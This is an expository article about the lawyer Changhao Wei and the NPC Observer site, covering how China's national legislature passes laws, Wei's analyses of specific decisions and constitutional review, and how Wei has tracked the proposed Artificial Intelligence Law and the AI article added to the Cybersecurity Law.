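# Changhao Wei, NPC Observer and the Coverage of China's AI Legislation

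## Changhao Wei's career and the legislature Wei covers

Changhao Wei is a China-born, Harvard-trained lawyer who writes in English about China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). Wei founded and edits NPC Observer, a free website that tracks Chinese bills from the first official plan to the final vote. Its coverage has included a proposed Artificial Intelligence Law, a comprehensive national statute that would go beyond China's existing rules on particular uses of AI.

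The NPC meets in full once a year. Attention abroad then goes mostly to announcements by the premier and other officials, and much less to the legislature's own work, as Tiezzi noted in *Changhao Wei on the Role of China's National People's Congress* (2023), an interview for the magazine *The Diplomat*. Yet most national laws pass in other months, and the official papers are mostly in Chinese. Readers outside China can look up on Wei's site whether a bill exists, who drafted it and when it might pass.

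### Career

Wei grew up in China and holds a J.D. from Harvard Law School, according to Table.Briefings' interview *Changhao Wei* (March 2025). Wei started NPC Observer in October 2016 to help readers of English understand the Chinese legislature, as Wei recounted in *About NPC Observer Monthly* (2025). Wei joined Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center in 2021.

Wei's title there varied. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Changhao Wei* (2022), the notice of a talk for reporters just before that year's NPC session, lists Wei as a "Fellow", and the Jamestown Foundation's undated biography, *Changhao Wei*, as a "Postdoctoral Fellow". By March 2023 Wei was both a fellow and an associate research scholar in law, and still held both titles two years later. In June 2023 Wei also started a newsletter, *NPC Observer Monthly*.

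The center runs cooperative projects with Chinese scholars and, where possible, Chinese officials. Wei told Table.Briefings that these exchanges look at what the United States has done, and what China might learn from it, in fields including regulatory reform, criminal procedure, antidiscrimination, juvenile rights, data governance and AI regulation. Wei said that relations between the two governments were poor but that Chinese experts still looked to foreign practice, "even though they may not admit to that officially". The center as a whole worked on AI regulation, while Wei's own project there was the legislature, particularly how it makes laws and enforces the Constitution.

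### NPC Observer as a publication

The site's most regular product is a preview of each session of the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC), the smaller permanent body that passes most national laws. About a week before a session, the NPCSC's leaders settle on a proposed agenda. The preview then covers each bill in turn, giving the number of times it has come up before and a guess at when it will pass.

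When the June 2026 session opened, for example, the official readout showed that the State Council, China's central government, had also submitted an amendment to the Lawyers Law. In Chinese usage, an "amendment" changes a law article by article, while a "revision" replaces the whole text. From the label alone, NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) for June concluded that the bill was unlikely to be the full overhaul the State Council had planned for the year. It forecast a second and final review in late August, because a related pilot scheme for Hong Kong and Macao lawyers was due to expire on October 5. The August edition, NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), reported that the bill was on the agenda for its second review.

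NPC Observer supports its previews with a page for each major bill or law. Its *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2025) is typical. It names the body that drafted the latest amendment and the body that submitted it, and lists every official legislative plan since the late 1990s that included the project. It also gives the dates of both rounds of deliberation in 2021 and 2022, lists the legislative records from the first explanation to the presidential order, and links to any public drafts. A monthly calendar adds the bills open for public comment and the deadline. NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar October 2025* (2025) listed bills ranging from one on hazardous chemicals to an amendment of the Cybersecurity Law, all open until October 11.

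Some of the most useful material is archival. In 2024 Wei compiled searchable, citable copies of the NPCSC's annual legislative plans back to 2008 and its oversight plans back to 2007. *Year in Review* (2024) notes that a few of these documents had appeared only in expensive official yearbooks. Translation has since become a larger part of the work. In *Year in Review* (2025), Wei and Hu wrote that large language models had made it much easier to translate long, jargon-heavy policy reports well, and that they planned to translate more of them in 2026.

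Wei does much of the writing but has regular help. Wei's name is on all twelve issues of NPC Observer Monthly published between late May and the end of December 2025, and Taige Hu shares the byline on three. Jamie P. Horsley contributed a guest commentary on the 2025 Private Economy Promotion Law, and Wei worked with a group of Chinese environmental law scholars led by Feng Ge on an analysis of China's new environmental code in NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026). Several people write and revise the longer explainers over several years. Shuhao Fan wrote the one on the legislature's legal staff in 2018, with Wei and Xiaoyuan Zhang as editors, and Wei and Hu revised it in 2021 and again in 2025.

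All of this is free, though readers can donate through paid newsletter subscriptions, which include nothing extra. Wei uses the main site for routine coverage and reference material, and the newsletter for monthly recaps and more tentative first-person comment.

The audience is small for a news site. In 2025 the main site published 35 posts and had almost 128,000 pageviews from just over 67,000 visitors, according to Wei and Hu. Pageviews were down about 10 percent from 2024, the best year so far, when Wei counted about 142,000. The newsletter also passed 1,000 subscribers in 2024. The United States had the most readers in both years, followed in 2025 by Hong Kong and mainland China. Many visitors seem to use the site for reference. The most popular new post of 2025 was the agenda and daily schedule of the NPC's annual session, and old posts on how the NPC allocates its seats and how China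 changes its leaders still drew significant traffic.

### The end of the Yale fellowship

In the May 7, 2026 newsletter issue, *2025 Recording & Review Report*, Wei (2026) wrote that the fellowship would end in July and that the next steps were still open. The newsletter would become sporadic, and Wei dropped a triple issue planned for the winter. On the main site, Wei would at least continue to cover legislative sessions, public consultations and major breaking news, perhaps more slowly, but would pause in-depth analyses and explainers, including a detailed breakdown of the environmental code. The site would turn ten in October, and Wei had "every intention of keeping it going".

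The site continued after the fellowship ended. Its preview of the late-August session is dated August 21, 2026, and covers ten bills in the usual detail. The traceable record ends there and shows no new position for Wei and nothing to mark the tenth anniversary. The lack of records is weak evidence that neither happened, and no reason to think the site has closed.

### The legislature

The full NPC has almost 3,000 delegates, who serve part-time and meet for about a week each March. On paper it is the highest organ of the state. It alone can amend the Constitution, fill the top state offices, approve the national budget and pass what the Constitution calls "basic laws", such as the Civil Code. But it does only a small share of ordinary lawmaking. In *Deconstructing the 2022 NPC*, the slides for the correspondents' club talk, Wei (2022) attributes this partly to the NPC having too many delegates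 and too little time in session, and partly to the delegates' lack of expertise and of control over their own agenda.

Most of the work therefore falls to the NPCSC, which has about 170 members. According to NPC Observer's summary of the constitutional division, it can enact any law that is not "basic" and can partly amend the basic ones. It usually meets every two months for a few days. Wei and Hu counted six sessions in 2025, totaling 24 days. In those sessions and the NPC's week in March, the two bodies passed six new laws and made major changes to thirteen others. Because time on the agenda is scarce, whoever allocates it has much of the influence over Chinese legislation.

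Formally that is the Council of Chairpersons, made up of the NPCSC's chairperson, vice-chairpersons and secretary-general. Under Article 25 of the NPC's Organic Law, as amended (National People's Congress, 2021), the Council drafts the agenda of each session and decides how long the session lasts and where submitted bills go next. It also chooses when a bill comes to a vote, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs* (2025). Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) describes the Council's work on November 4, during a session. The Council heard reports on changes to four drafts, including the bill against cross-border corruption that first came up in August. It also reviewed a draft decision to ratify the agreement that sets up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a treaty matter separate from the AI law. It then sent the revised documents back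 to the session.

The NPC also has ten special committees. China Daily's *National People's Congress* lists them all, from ethnic affairs to social development. The committees are made up of NPC delegates, and they draft some bills and study those that other delegates propose. Once a bill is on the agenda, only the Constitution and Law Committee can put a revised text before the legislature, after weighing opinions from all sides in what Chinese law calls "unified deliberations".

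In practice the committee relies heavily on the Legislative Affairs Commission, the NPCSC's professional staff body. *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (Fan, Wei and Hu, 2018) explains why. As of July 2025 the committee had nineteen members, only eleven of them full-time by the site's count, and no staff of its own. The Commission has more than 200 employees, nearly all unelected civil servants and most probably trained in law. It drafts the legislative plans and some important bills, collects comments on pending drafts and recommends changes to the committee. It also reviews lower-level legislation against national law and the Constitution.

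All these bodies work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Party leadership must approve the NPCSC's five-year legislative plan, and the NPCSC's own Party group approves the annual ones. The NPCSC must also ask for the leadership's instructions on major issues that arise while a bill is pending and, according to NPC Observer, is unlikely to depart from them. Wei still sees more room for real changes to bills in the NPCSC than in the full NPC, which has never voted anything down.

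### How a bill becomes law

A law normally starts as an entry in a legislative plan, with one body assigned to lead the drafting, usually a State Council agency, a special committee or the Legislative Affairs Commission. Delegates can also propose bills at the annual session, but as of 2022 none of their legislative bills had reached the agenda since 1982. Drafting can take years, and the drafters repeatedly consult other agencies and private interests. Some ministries publish a draft for comment before the legislature receives a bill.

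NPCSC members get the text of the bill seven days before the session, according to China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026). The sponsor explains the bill in a plenary meeting, and members then discuss it in small groups. After the session, the NPCSC normally puts the draft online for public comment. It has done so with the first draft of almost every bill since April 2008, and in 2013 it began to include later drafts except the final one.

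The Commission sorts the comments and writes an internal brief. The Constitution and Law Committee and the NPCSC's members see the brief but not the comments, so the Commission's staff could in principle filter what reaches them, as Fan and colleagues point out. The committee then produces a new draft and a document explaining the main changes, and the cycle starts again at a later session.

The NPCSC normally reviews a bill three times, at three different sessions, before voting on it. Two reviews are enough if the parties concerned largely agree. One is enough for a very narrow bill or a partial amendment on which there is basic agreement and, since March 2023, for any bill in an "emergency situation". To pass, a bill needs a majority of all sitting NPCSC members, not just those present. The president, who has no veto, then signs an order to promulgate it.

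NPC Observer's *Term Review* (2023) measured how this works in practice, using all 110 bills that the NPC and the NPCSC passed in the 2018–2023 term.

| Number of reviews | Bills passed | Time from first review to passage |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19 | Within a single session |
| Two | 36 | 4.6 months on average |
| Three | 51 | 9.8 months on average |
| Four or more | 4 | 20 to 56 months |

Bills that went through three reviews waited an average of 6.6 months between the first and second reviews but only 3.2 months between the second and third, because an unwritten NPCSC norm requires the main disputes to be largely settled before the second review. New laws tended to need at least three reviews, as 28 of the term's 45 did. The slowest bill, a revision of the Securities Law that was interrupted by the 2015 stock market crash, took 56 months. The figures were similar in the previous term, so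 the site uses them for its forecasts. They count only from the first review, so they don't help predict how long a project may stay in a plan or with a ministry before then.

When a law goes to the full NPC, the NPCSC reviews the bill first, usually twice. The delegates take the final vote in March, typically five to nine months after the first review, and by then little is left to change.

The NPCSC can also drop a bill, as it did in June 2024, when it permanently shelved two under a procedure it had used only four times before. Bills that pass unexpectedly quickly may matter more to anyone who relies on the calendar. The NPCSC does not have to disclose that a bill exists before passing it. It passed the Hong Kong National Security Law in 2020 after two reviews in twelve days, and in 2025 it put the Private Economy Promotion Law through three reviews in quick succession without the customary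 public comment on the second draft.

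## Wei's writing on lawmaking and constitutional review

Journalists often call the NPC a rubber stamp. If that were the whole story, there would be little reason to follow its bills as closely as Wei does, but the label has good evidence behind it. The full NPC has never rejected a law, a report or an appointment, as Wei acknowledged to Table.Briefings. About 2,760 delegates voted at the March 2026 session, and none of the three new laws drew more than ten votes against or abstentions, according to Wei's list of the session's documents and votes. The Supreme People's Court's work report received the least support, at almost 98 percent.

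Wei mostly replies that the critics are looking at the wrong body. In the 2023 *Diplomat* interview, Wei said that the NPCSC had passed almost 25 pieces of legislation a year over the previous decade, compared with two for the full NPC, and had adopted almost 90 percent of the laws then on the books. Bills do change there, sometimes drastically, and Wei told Table.Briefings that the changes draw on the views of government agencies, experts and the public as well as lawmakers. A few bills fail, including the two that the NPCSC shelved in 2024, according to NPC Observer: a draft law on compulsory civil enforcement and a draft decision to let the State Council test reforms of rural residential land. Wei also gives the part-time delegates some credit, saying they can press their constituents' interests on the environment, health care, housing or transportation, though not on political rights.

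Wei thinks the Communist Party's growing role under Xi Jinping has strengthened the NPC in its dealings with other state bodies. NPC bodies now draft more of the important bills themselves and get involved early in the ones that other agencies draft, and the NPCSC demands more reports from the State Council. But the NPC has not become more independent of the Party. Wei said in the *Diplomat* interview that the aim is to make it "a more effective agent of and proxy for the party".

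Wei also concedes that the March sessions are "highly orchestrated" and that provincial authorities choose delegates for political loyalty as well as ability. Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, the approval rate for the top court's and top prosecutors' reports once fell to around 80 percent. Wei told Table.Briefings that such protest votes have become less common, partly because loyalty now counts for more in the selection of delegates.

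Wei's view of the NPC falls between those of other specialists. The Brookings Institution collected several of their views in *What to look out for at this year's meeting of China's legislature* (Czin and Pearson, 2026). Ryan Hass writes there that the NPC is known as a rubber stamp and "has earned this reputation". Jamie P. Horsley calls the label incomplete, for much the same reasons as Wei, but goes further and argues that Party leadership "does not necessarily equate to control", whereas Wei thinks the Party "ultimately controls everything".

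Wei's reply is convincing on whether bills change before they become law. It does little to show that the legislature could stop something the Party leadership wants, and Wei doesn't claim that it could. Wei also doesn't say in the interviews how many bills change in substance, or at whose insistence. Wei's articles on particular decisions are better evidence, partly because they include a case in which the NPCSC hardly deliberated.

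### The retirement-age decision

China set its retirement ages in the 1950s, at 60 for men, 55 for white-collar women and 50 for blue-collar women. They did not change for more than six decades, while life expectancy rose from under 49 years to 78. The Party put later retirement on its reform agenda in 2013, but state media polls repeatedly showed overwhelming opposition, and no concrete plan appeared. In July 2024 the Party repeated the goal at its Third Plenum, a major policy meeting of its Central Committee. On September 10 the NPCSC suddenly announced that it was considering a bill, which it passed three days later.

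Over 15 years, the decision moves men's retirement age up to 63, that of women in managerial or specialist posts to 58, and that of all other women to 55. It also gradually raises the minimum pension contribution period from 15 to 20 years and lets eligible employees retire up to three years earlier or later.

Wei and Hu (2025), in *Delaying Retirement via Procedural Shortcut*, an article for the *Made in China Journal*, write that the NPCSC reviewed the bill once instead of the usual three times and did not seek public comment, and that there were none of the usual signs that the bill was coming. The legislature had known about it for weeks, since the State Council submitted the bill in early August and it went on the agenda on August 27, according to a senior official of the Legislative Affairs Commission cited in *China takes steady steps to raise retirement age* (Zhang and Xu), a Xinhua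 report from the day of the vote.

The form of the bill made this possible. The NPCSC can legislate through what Chinese scholars call a "quasi-statutory decision", which has the force of a statute but is not one. Since 1987 its rules have let it pass such decisions after a single review without public comment. They are usually short and deal with narrow or urgent matters. The retirement decision has five brief articles, but it attaches a long set of State Council "Measures" that contain the new contribution periods, the flexible retirement scheme and detailed charts for looking up one's retirement date. Wei and Hu argue that the attached Measures make the decision much closer to an ordinary statute.

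They also noticed that the main text "approved" the Measures. In Chinese legislative practice, that wording suggests lawmakers had less room than usual to propose changes, and perhaps had to vote on the document as it stood. The official report on the bill fits this reading, since it covers only lawmakers' comments on the five short articles. Before 1982, the State Council could not issue binding regulations of its own, and the NPCSC used to approve its documents in this way. Wei and Hu see no need for the practice now and consider it legally dubious.

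Wei and Hu's broader legal argument is less secure. In March 2023 the NPC added an article to the Legislation Law, which governs how China makes laws. The article applies the law's "relevant provisions" to quasi-statutory decisions. Wei and Hu, like some Chinese scholars, take this to mean that a decision changing a generally applicable legal scheme must go through the same steps as a statute. They admit that the clause is "cryptic", and the NPCSC evidently did not read it their way. But they can fault the NPCSC without this argument, because its rules didn't prevent it from holding more reviews or asking for comments.

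Wei and Hu think that the government avoided public consultation because it wanted to present the reform as a fait accompli. Labor contract legislation in 2007 and 2012 had together drawn almost 750,000 comments, and the retirement reform would probably have drawn many hostile ones and been delayed by months or years. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the circumstances and the drafting, and cite no internal record of the decision. They say only that the State Council "may have deliberately exploited" the shorter procedure.

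They also argue that even a few more months of consultation could have won the reform some acceptance, and that the shortcut damaged the legislature's credibility and will make the next unpopular reform harder. This is the weakest part of the article. By their own account, most comments would probably have opposed the reform, so consultation would have helped only if the government had been willing to bargain over the details, which they think it was trying to avoid. The damage is also hard to measure. Of more than 5,200 replies to Xinhua's announcement on the social network Weibo, only about two dozen were still visible four days later, and none of those was critical. Most complaints the press recorded were about livelihoods, and few attacked the procedure directly. Many people did repost a 2013 newspaper commentary warning that raising the age without due process would "breach the contract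 with an entire generation", which is the best sign that people cared about procedure, but censors soon removed the reposts.

Wei and Hu conclude that four decades of reform have left the legislature with fragile promises. The NPCSC began adding reviews in 1983 because its leaders thought that hasty deliberation made for unstable laws, and it has published almost 350 drafts for comment since 2008. It has made few exceptions, but Horsley notes that they include the 2020 Hong Kong National Security Law and the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. These are among the bills where outside comment would have mattered most, so "fragile" seems accurate.

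### The dispute over petty-offense records

In late 2025 the NPCSC faced a similar accusation over a different law, and this time Wei largely defended it. The Public Security Administration Punishments Law covers nearly 200 minor offenses, such as street brawls, petty theft and drug use, which are not crimes but can lead to up to 15 days in detention. The NPCSC revised the law in June 2025, adding Article 136, which requires the police to seal the records of all these offenses except from those with lawful authority to request them. Caixin's *China’s Top Legislature Proposes Sealing All Records of Minor Offenses* (2025) reported that this could remove barriers to education and work for millions of people each year.

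Article 136 drew little attention until November 27, when a drug rehabilitation center in Xinjiang posted a video about it on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and singled out drug offenses. In a comment that went viral, a local tourism bureau's account asked which "young master" had been using drugs, implying that the provision was meant to protect the children of the rich and powerful. Some users accused law professors who had supported record sealing, particularly Zhao Hong and Lao Dongyan, of slipping their own agenda into the law. Others pointed out that the public had never had a chance to comment on the final version of Article 136.

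Wei and Hu's *Understanding China’s Controversy Over Sealing Petty Offense Records* (2025), written for *The Diplomat*, dismisses the charge against the professors as a conspiracy theory. It accepts that there was no consultation on the final wording but says the NPCSC "acted by the book (such as it is)".

The dates support this. The second draft, from June 2024, sealed minors' records, according to City News Service's *China Clarifies Sealing of Minor Offense Records Under Revised Law* (2025). The third extended this to everyone. NPC Observer's page on the law shows that the NPCSC took up the third draft on June 24, 2025 and passed it on June 27, after asking for comments on only the first two drafts. It broke no rule, because the usual exemption for final drafts applied. Unlike the retirement decision, the revision went through three reviews over 22 months. Still, a norm gives the public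 very little protection if it lets the legislature extend a provision from minors to everyone three days before the vote, and the phrase "such as it is" suggests that Wei and Hu know this.

Wei's main complaint in NPC Observer's *What the Controversy Over Sealing Petty-Offense Records Says About Public Engagement* (2025) is about public engagement in general. Wei argues that the NPCSC's ways of informing and consulting people may be malfunctioning, so that it can't accurately gauge public opinion or tell the public what it is doing. Wei thinks this matters all the more because the legislature "lacks meaningful electoral accountability".

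The evidence on informing the public is quite good. Caixin had reported the change the day before the vote, and the text was public from June, yet Sixth Tone's *Revised Law Sparks Debate in China Over Petty Offense Privacy* (2025) found that the change got wide attention only after the video. It is harder to know whether better consultation would have prevented the uproar. The video was slanted, and people might have ignored a third draft as they ignored the finished law. The public did notice another provision of the same law in time. The first draft would have banned clothing that "hurts the feelings of the Chinese people"; the clause made headlines in the fall of 2023, and the NPCSC later dropped it.

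The legislature took almost four weeks to respond. On December 23, officials of the Legislative Affairs Commission gave a detailed explanation to the state news agency Xinhua. NPC Observer, in a report headlined "NPC (Finally) Responds", wrote that the officials rejected the claims of improper influence and said that sealing drug-use records was consistent with longstanding policy. Article 136 took effect unchanged on January 1, 2026.

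### Recording and review in 2025

The treatment of people with criminal records also came up in the legislature's work on constitutional review. Under "recording and review", the NPCSC checks lower-level legislation against national law and the Constitution, and any citizen can ask it to review a particular rule. The Legislative Affairs Commission does most of this work and has reported on it every year since 2017. According to Wei's *2025 Recording & Review Report*, citizens and organizations submitted 6,705 requests in 2025, more than in any earlier year and almost four in five of them online. The Commission disclosed 11 cases in which legislation had failed review.

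The Commission selects the cases it publishes, as Wei notes, and many requests may concern the same rule, so dividing 11 by 6,705 doesn't give a success rate. Because the cases are selected, they also can't show how the Commission handles requests it would rather not discuss.

The most interesting case concerns household registration, or hukou, in Shanghai. Hukou ties Chinese citizens to a particular place and affects their access to public services there. Shanghai barred residence permit holders with criminal records from applying for a permanent local hukou. Citizens challenged this restriction after the city updated its rules in December 2024. The Commission sided with them, and Shanghai repealed the restriction in November 2025.

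Wei finds three separate grounds in the Commission's short explanation. The requirement was inconsistent with the constitutional principle that citizens are equal before the law, it had no basis in national legislation, and it conflicted with the Third Plenum's call for a system to seal the records of minor offenses. Wei writes that the Commission "seems" to have treated these grounds as independent. The caution is warranted, because the Commission lists them one after another and then calls the requirement unnecessary and unreasonable, so it is unclear whether equality alone would have been enough. The Constitution and Party policy both weighed against the requirement, so the case gives little evidence of what the Commission would do if they conflicted.

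A year earlier, the Commission had already rejected local documents that denied welfare benefits to people with criminal records or permanently barred them from certain professions. Wei told Table.Briefings that the benefits ruling relied on the constitutional right to material assistance from the state, and that constitutional review "will not vigorously enforce political rights like the freedom of speech". Another of the 2025 cases concerned cities, including Hangzhou and Guangzhou, that let only people with a local hukou register motorized tricycles for the disabled. The Commission called this "unnecessary differential treatment". Wei reads this as an equality argument, though the Commission preferred not to call it one.

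In a case from Chongqing, Wei's reasoning is stricter than the Commission's. The city's legislature had required rail operators to put up signs in accordance with "municipal standards". Under the national Standardization Law, local standards can only be advisory, and citizens complained that Chongqing had made them compulsory. The Commission agreed that one could read the provision that way, but it did not ask for a revision and only recommended that Chongqing interpret the provision consistently with national law.

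Wei thinks that a local legislature may make a standard binding if it adopts a specific version of that standard, because it then knows what it is enacting. Chongqing's legislature instead adopted all local signage standards, present and future. A city agency could therefore change the operators' legal duties by rewriting a standard, without a vote in the legislature. Wei concludes that the legislature had in effect handed its lawmaking power to the agencies, which China's division of legislative authority does not allow.

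This seems right about the text as written. The Commission could answer that if everyone treats the standards as advisory, the agencies have gained no lawmaking power, and that the provision carries no penalty. But that answer leaves a misleading sentence in force and relies on officials to read it correctly. Another of the year's cases shows how this can go wrong. A provincial high court had issued a document letting courts restart the statutory deadline for deciding a case whenever the parties changed, which only national law can allow. By the time the Commission looked into it, the court had already repealed the document, but so irregularly that some lower courts were still applying it, and the court had to repeal it again.

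### Other outlets

Wei has also written on subjects further from the NPCSC's daily work. In the Brookings collection, Wei examined the Law on National Development Plans shortly before the NPC passed it in March 2026. The bill required the State Council to get the central Party leadership's approval before sending the legislature a draft five-year plan or an evaluation of one. No existing statute gave the leadership such specific procedural roles, and Wei worried that the legislature would receive only sanitized evaluations. *Legal Obstacles to #MeToo Cases in China's Courts*, a 2021 article by Longarino, Ren and Wei for the Jamestown Foundation, found that survivors rarely sued their harassers, while many employees successfully sued companies that had fired them for sexual harassment. It also found that defamation suits against survivors who spoke out were common.

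## How Wei has followed the proposed Artificial Intelligence Law

Wei has never had an official draft of the Artificial Intelligence Law to analyze, only entries in legislative plans, promises in work reports and a few sentences a year from an NPC committee. NPC Observer covered the subject in September 2023, when it appeared in a five-year legislative plan. Wei began covering it regularly in early 2024, with the first of the annual newsletter issues on "delegate bills", the proposals that NPC delegates submit each March. One of the 2023 bills had called for an AI law.

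Wei has not stated a personal reason for following the AI law. The newsletter issues cover whatever Wei finds "interesting or important" in the committees' reports. In the Table.Briefings interview, Wei did not link these updates to the Yale center's work on AI regulation.

### How the legislature answers delegate bills

A delegate bill is a request for the legislature itself to act, nearly always by passing or changing a law, and it needs the support of a delegation or at least 30 delegates. Wei's explainer for NPC Observer, *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024), describes how the session's secretariat screens these bills and concludes every year, in almost the same words, that nothing needs to be added to the agenda. The organizers have fixed the schedule in advance, and many of the bills are not ready for a vote. In 2021, the last year with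 data, only 51.8 percent came with a legislative text.

The bills then go to the NPC's special committees. AI bills go to the Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee. Over the next four to six months, the responsible committee sends each bill to the relevant ministries or Party bodies for comment and talks to the sponsors. It reports to the NPCSC in October or December. Because the bills are not public, these reports are often the best evidence of what the delegates wanted and how the ministries replied. The versions on the NPC's website are often incomplete, and the full ones come out later in the NPCSC's gazette, so Wei's updates appear early the following year.

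Wei sorts the committees' answers into five outcomes, starting with those closest to law:

1. The legislature passed the proposed law later that year, and the committee reports that the drafters considered the delegates' ideas.
2. A bill on the subject is already before the legislature, and the Constitution and Law Committee promises to study the proposals.
3. The project is in an NPCSC legislative plan, and the committee urges the drafters to speed up.
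4. The project is not in a plan but should be, and the committee recommends adding it in due course.
5. The committee considers a law premature or unnecessary, and may point to existing rules or ask for better enforcement.

Wei finds the last two groups the most informative because they can show which laws may be coming before any plan lists them, and which are not coming soon. The sorting takes some judgment because committees have no fixed set of answers to choose from, and they often agree that a law is desirable without committing anyone to write it.

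Wei's explainer draws on a study by Xing Binwen, a law professor at Jilin University, who examined committee reports covering 10,072 delegate bills from 1983 to 2015. Xing found that the bills influence lawmaking indirectly, by getting subjects into official plans and making drafters report on their progress. This can happen quickly, as when a 2021 bill on protecting black soil led an NPC committee to draft and submit a law the same year. But another committee acknowledged in 2002 that China needed a new household registration law, and the project did not become a formal entry in a five-year plan until 2023. It is therefore hard to predict from a committee's support for an AI law when one will pass.

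Delegates have also been submitting fewer bills. They introduced an average of 465 a year from 2013 to 2022, but only 269 in 2025 and 226 in 2026, the fewest in at least two decades according to Wei. In an earlier issue, *May 2025*, Wei (2025) tentatively attributed the decline to stricter vetting. Agencies now brief delegates on their priorities before the session, and delegations filter out some proposals. If Wei is right, the bills that pass this vetting are more likely to be ones the government already wants, and repeated calls for an AI law are weak evidence of independent pressure from delegates.

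### Ranks in the legislative plans

Wei also looks at where a project stands in the official plans. The five-year plan for the term ending in 2028, which NPC Observer (2023) translated in full, has three categories. Category I holds 79 bills that the drafters should submit during the term, Category II holds 51 that they should submit when conditions are ripe, and Category III names about a dozen subjects on which the legislature still wants research. In a companion analysis, NPC Observer (2023) calculated that the previous two legislatures had reviewed, though not necessarily passed, about 75 percent of Category I projects and 25 percent of those in Category II.

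The plan mentions AI in a paragraph at the end of Category I, not among the 79 titled projects. The paragraph lists subjects, including national security and defense, on which the legislature will schedule bills "at the appropriate time". AI had moved up from Category III in the previous plan. NPC Observer concluded that AI legislation would get the same priority as a Category I project, but that the legislature might still not consider an AI law during the term. The previous legislature passed a fair number of defense and security bills under similar language, so the paragraph has some practical weight, but it gives the AI law no title and assigns no one to draft it.

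The annual plans use different ranks. Some bills are due for review that year. Others are "backup projects", which will probably become law eventually but are unlikely to come up within the year. According to NPC Observer (2024), the 2024 plan ranked AI slightly below the backup projects. It listed 23 of them, then added several untitled subjects for research, including "the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

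### From preliminary research to a "framework draft"

Fang Lan and other delegates submitted the first bill that Wei covered. They argued that AI raised pressing problems of safety, ethics and privacy, and proposed a law that would protect human rights, regulate AI ethics, set up a regulatory framework and promote international cooperation. Wei (2024) reported in *January 2024* that the committee had disclosed that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and tort liability. The committee promised to study the main issues itself and to press the agencies to draft faster, so that an annual NPCSC plan could include an AI law "when the conditions are ripe".

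Wei did not assign this answer to any of the five outcomes. It best fits the fourth, since the committee wanted the law in an annual plan and did not suggest that it was already in one. The promise is close to standard wording, as that year's reports used much the same language about laws on plant protection and blood donation. The useful information was that agencies had started work and which questions they were working on.

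The 2024 bill, from Fang Yan and other delegates, emphasized protecting state secrets and preventing AI-driven espionage. In the next report, *February 2025* (Wei, 2025), published on the eve of that year's NPC session, Wei wrote that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had produced a "framework draft". The committee was still doing its own research and again promised to urge the drafters to hurry. This is the most specific information in any of Wei's reports on the law, though Wei doesn't describe the draft's contents or give a date for submitting it.

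The same issue also covers a Chips Law for the semiconductor industry, which another group of delegates had proposed. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, called for more debate on whether the law was necessary and feasible, and the committee agreed. Wei concluded that a Chips Law wouldn't be on the agenda soon. Wei's account of the AI report contains no such objection.

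Other projects were further along than the AI law, however. The environment ministry had completed a draft climate law. An NPC committee had formed a drafting team with 18 other agencies for a Digital Economy Promotion Law and hoped to submit a bill "as soon as possible". Even a finished draft can wait for years. An NPC committee reported in October 2022 that it had completed a draft law on Antarctic activities, which was still on the list for review in 2026. Wei made no forecast for the AI law, which seems right, because a framework draft is too little evidence for a forecast.

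In his 2025 report, Wei relayed the committee's description of AI legislation as a "research project" in the five-year plan and a "backup project" in the 2024 plan. The first label is misleading, because Wei uses "research project" in the same issue for Category III subjects such as climate legislation, while the AI wording is in Category I. The second is close enough, since the AI item comes right after the named backup projects. The plan's text is the better authority, though the NPCSC could wait under either category.

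The ministry's draft is not public, but several drafts by scholars are, and readers can easily mistake them for the ministry's. In August 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a "Model Law", which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) labels an "unofficial scholars' draft". A second version, released in April 2024, would require licences for AI activities on a "negative list" and simple registration for the rest.

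A second group of experts, including the law professors Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, wrote its own draft, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) dates to March 16, 2024. It specifies when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI, and it would generally allow developers to train models on copyrighted material. The introduction to the English translation of Zhang and Yang, in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, calls it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". This could mislead readers, because both groups' drafts are academics' proposals with no official standing. Wei's annual updates don't mention either draft.

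### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

On October 28, 2025, while the AI law was still being drafted, the NPCSC passed an amendment that added an article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. The Party's central cyberspace office and the Legislative Affairs Commission had drafted the amendment, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. The NPCSC reviewed it in September and again in October, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

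The new Article 20 begins by committing the state to support basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. It also covers ethical standards, risk monitoring, safety supervision, and infrastructure such as training data and computing power, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). These are broad instructions to the state, and a comprehensive law would have to settle much more, including who is liable when an AI system causes harm, a question the agencies had been researching since 2023.

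According to an AI-generated timeline in Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025), the September draft had no AI content, and the drafters added the article after suggestions from lawmakers and the public. If the timeline is correct, the article first appeared in the final draft, so the public had no chance to comment on its wording, as with the petty-offense provision a few months earlier.

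Wei covered the amendment only briefly. In *October 2025* (Wei, 2025), Wei called Article 20 "the first statutory provision on AI governance" and noted that it had already generated much commentary. Wei recommended an analysis by the business site China Briefing and supplied a chart in Chinese comparing the old and new texts. The issue's main analysis was about neighborhood committees. Readers who want to know what Article 20 requires will need other sources.

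Unlike Wei, Caixin saw the amendment as part of a shift away from a single AI law, "which has been stalled", toward rules for particular sectors. Caixin's summary cites Zhang Yanlai, a lawyer who considers it more practical to add AI clauses to existing laws because a comprehensive law is not ready.

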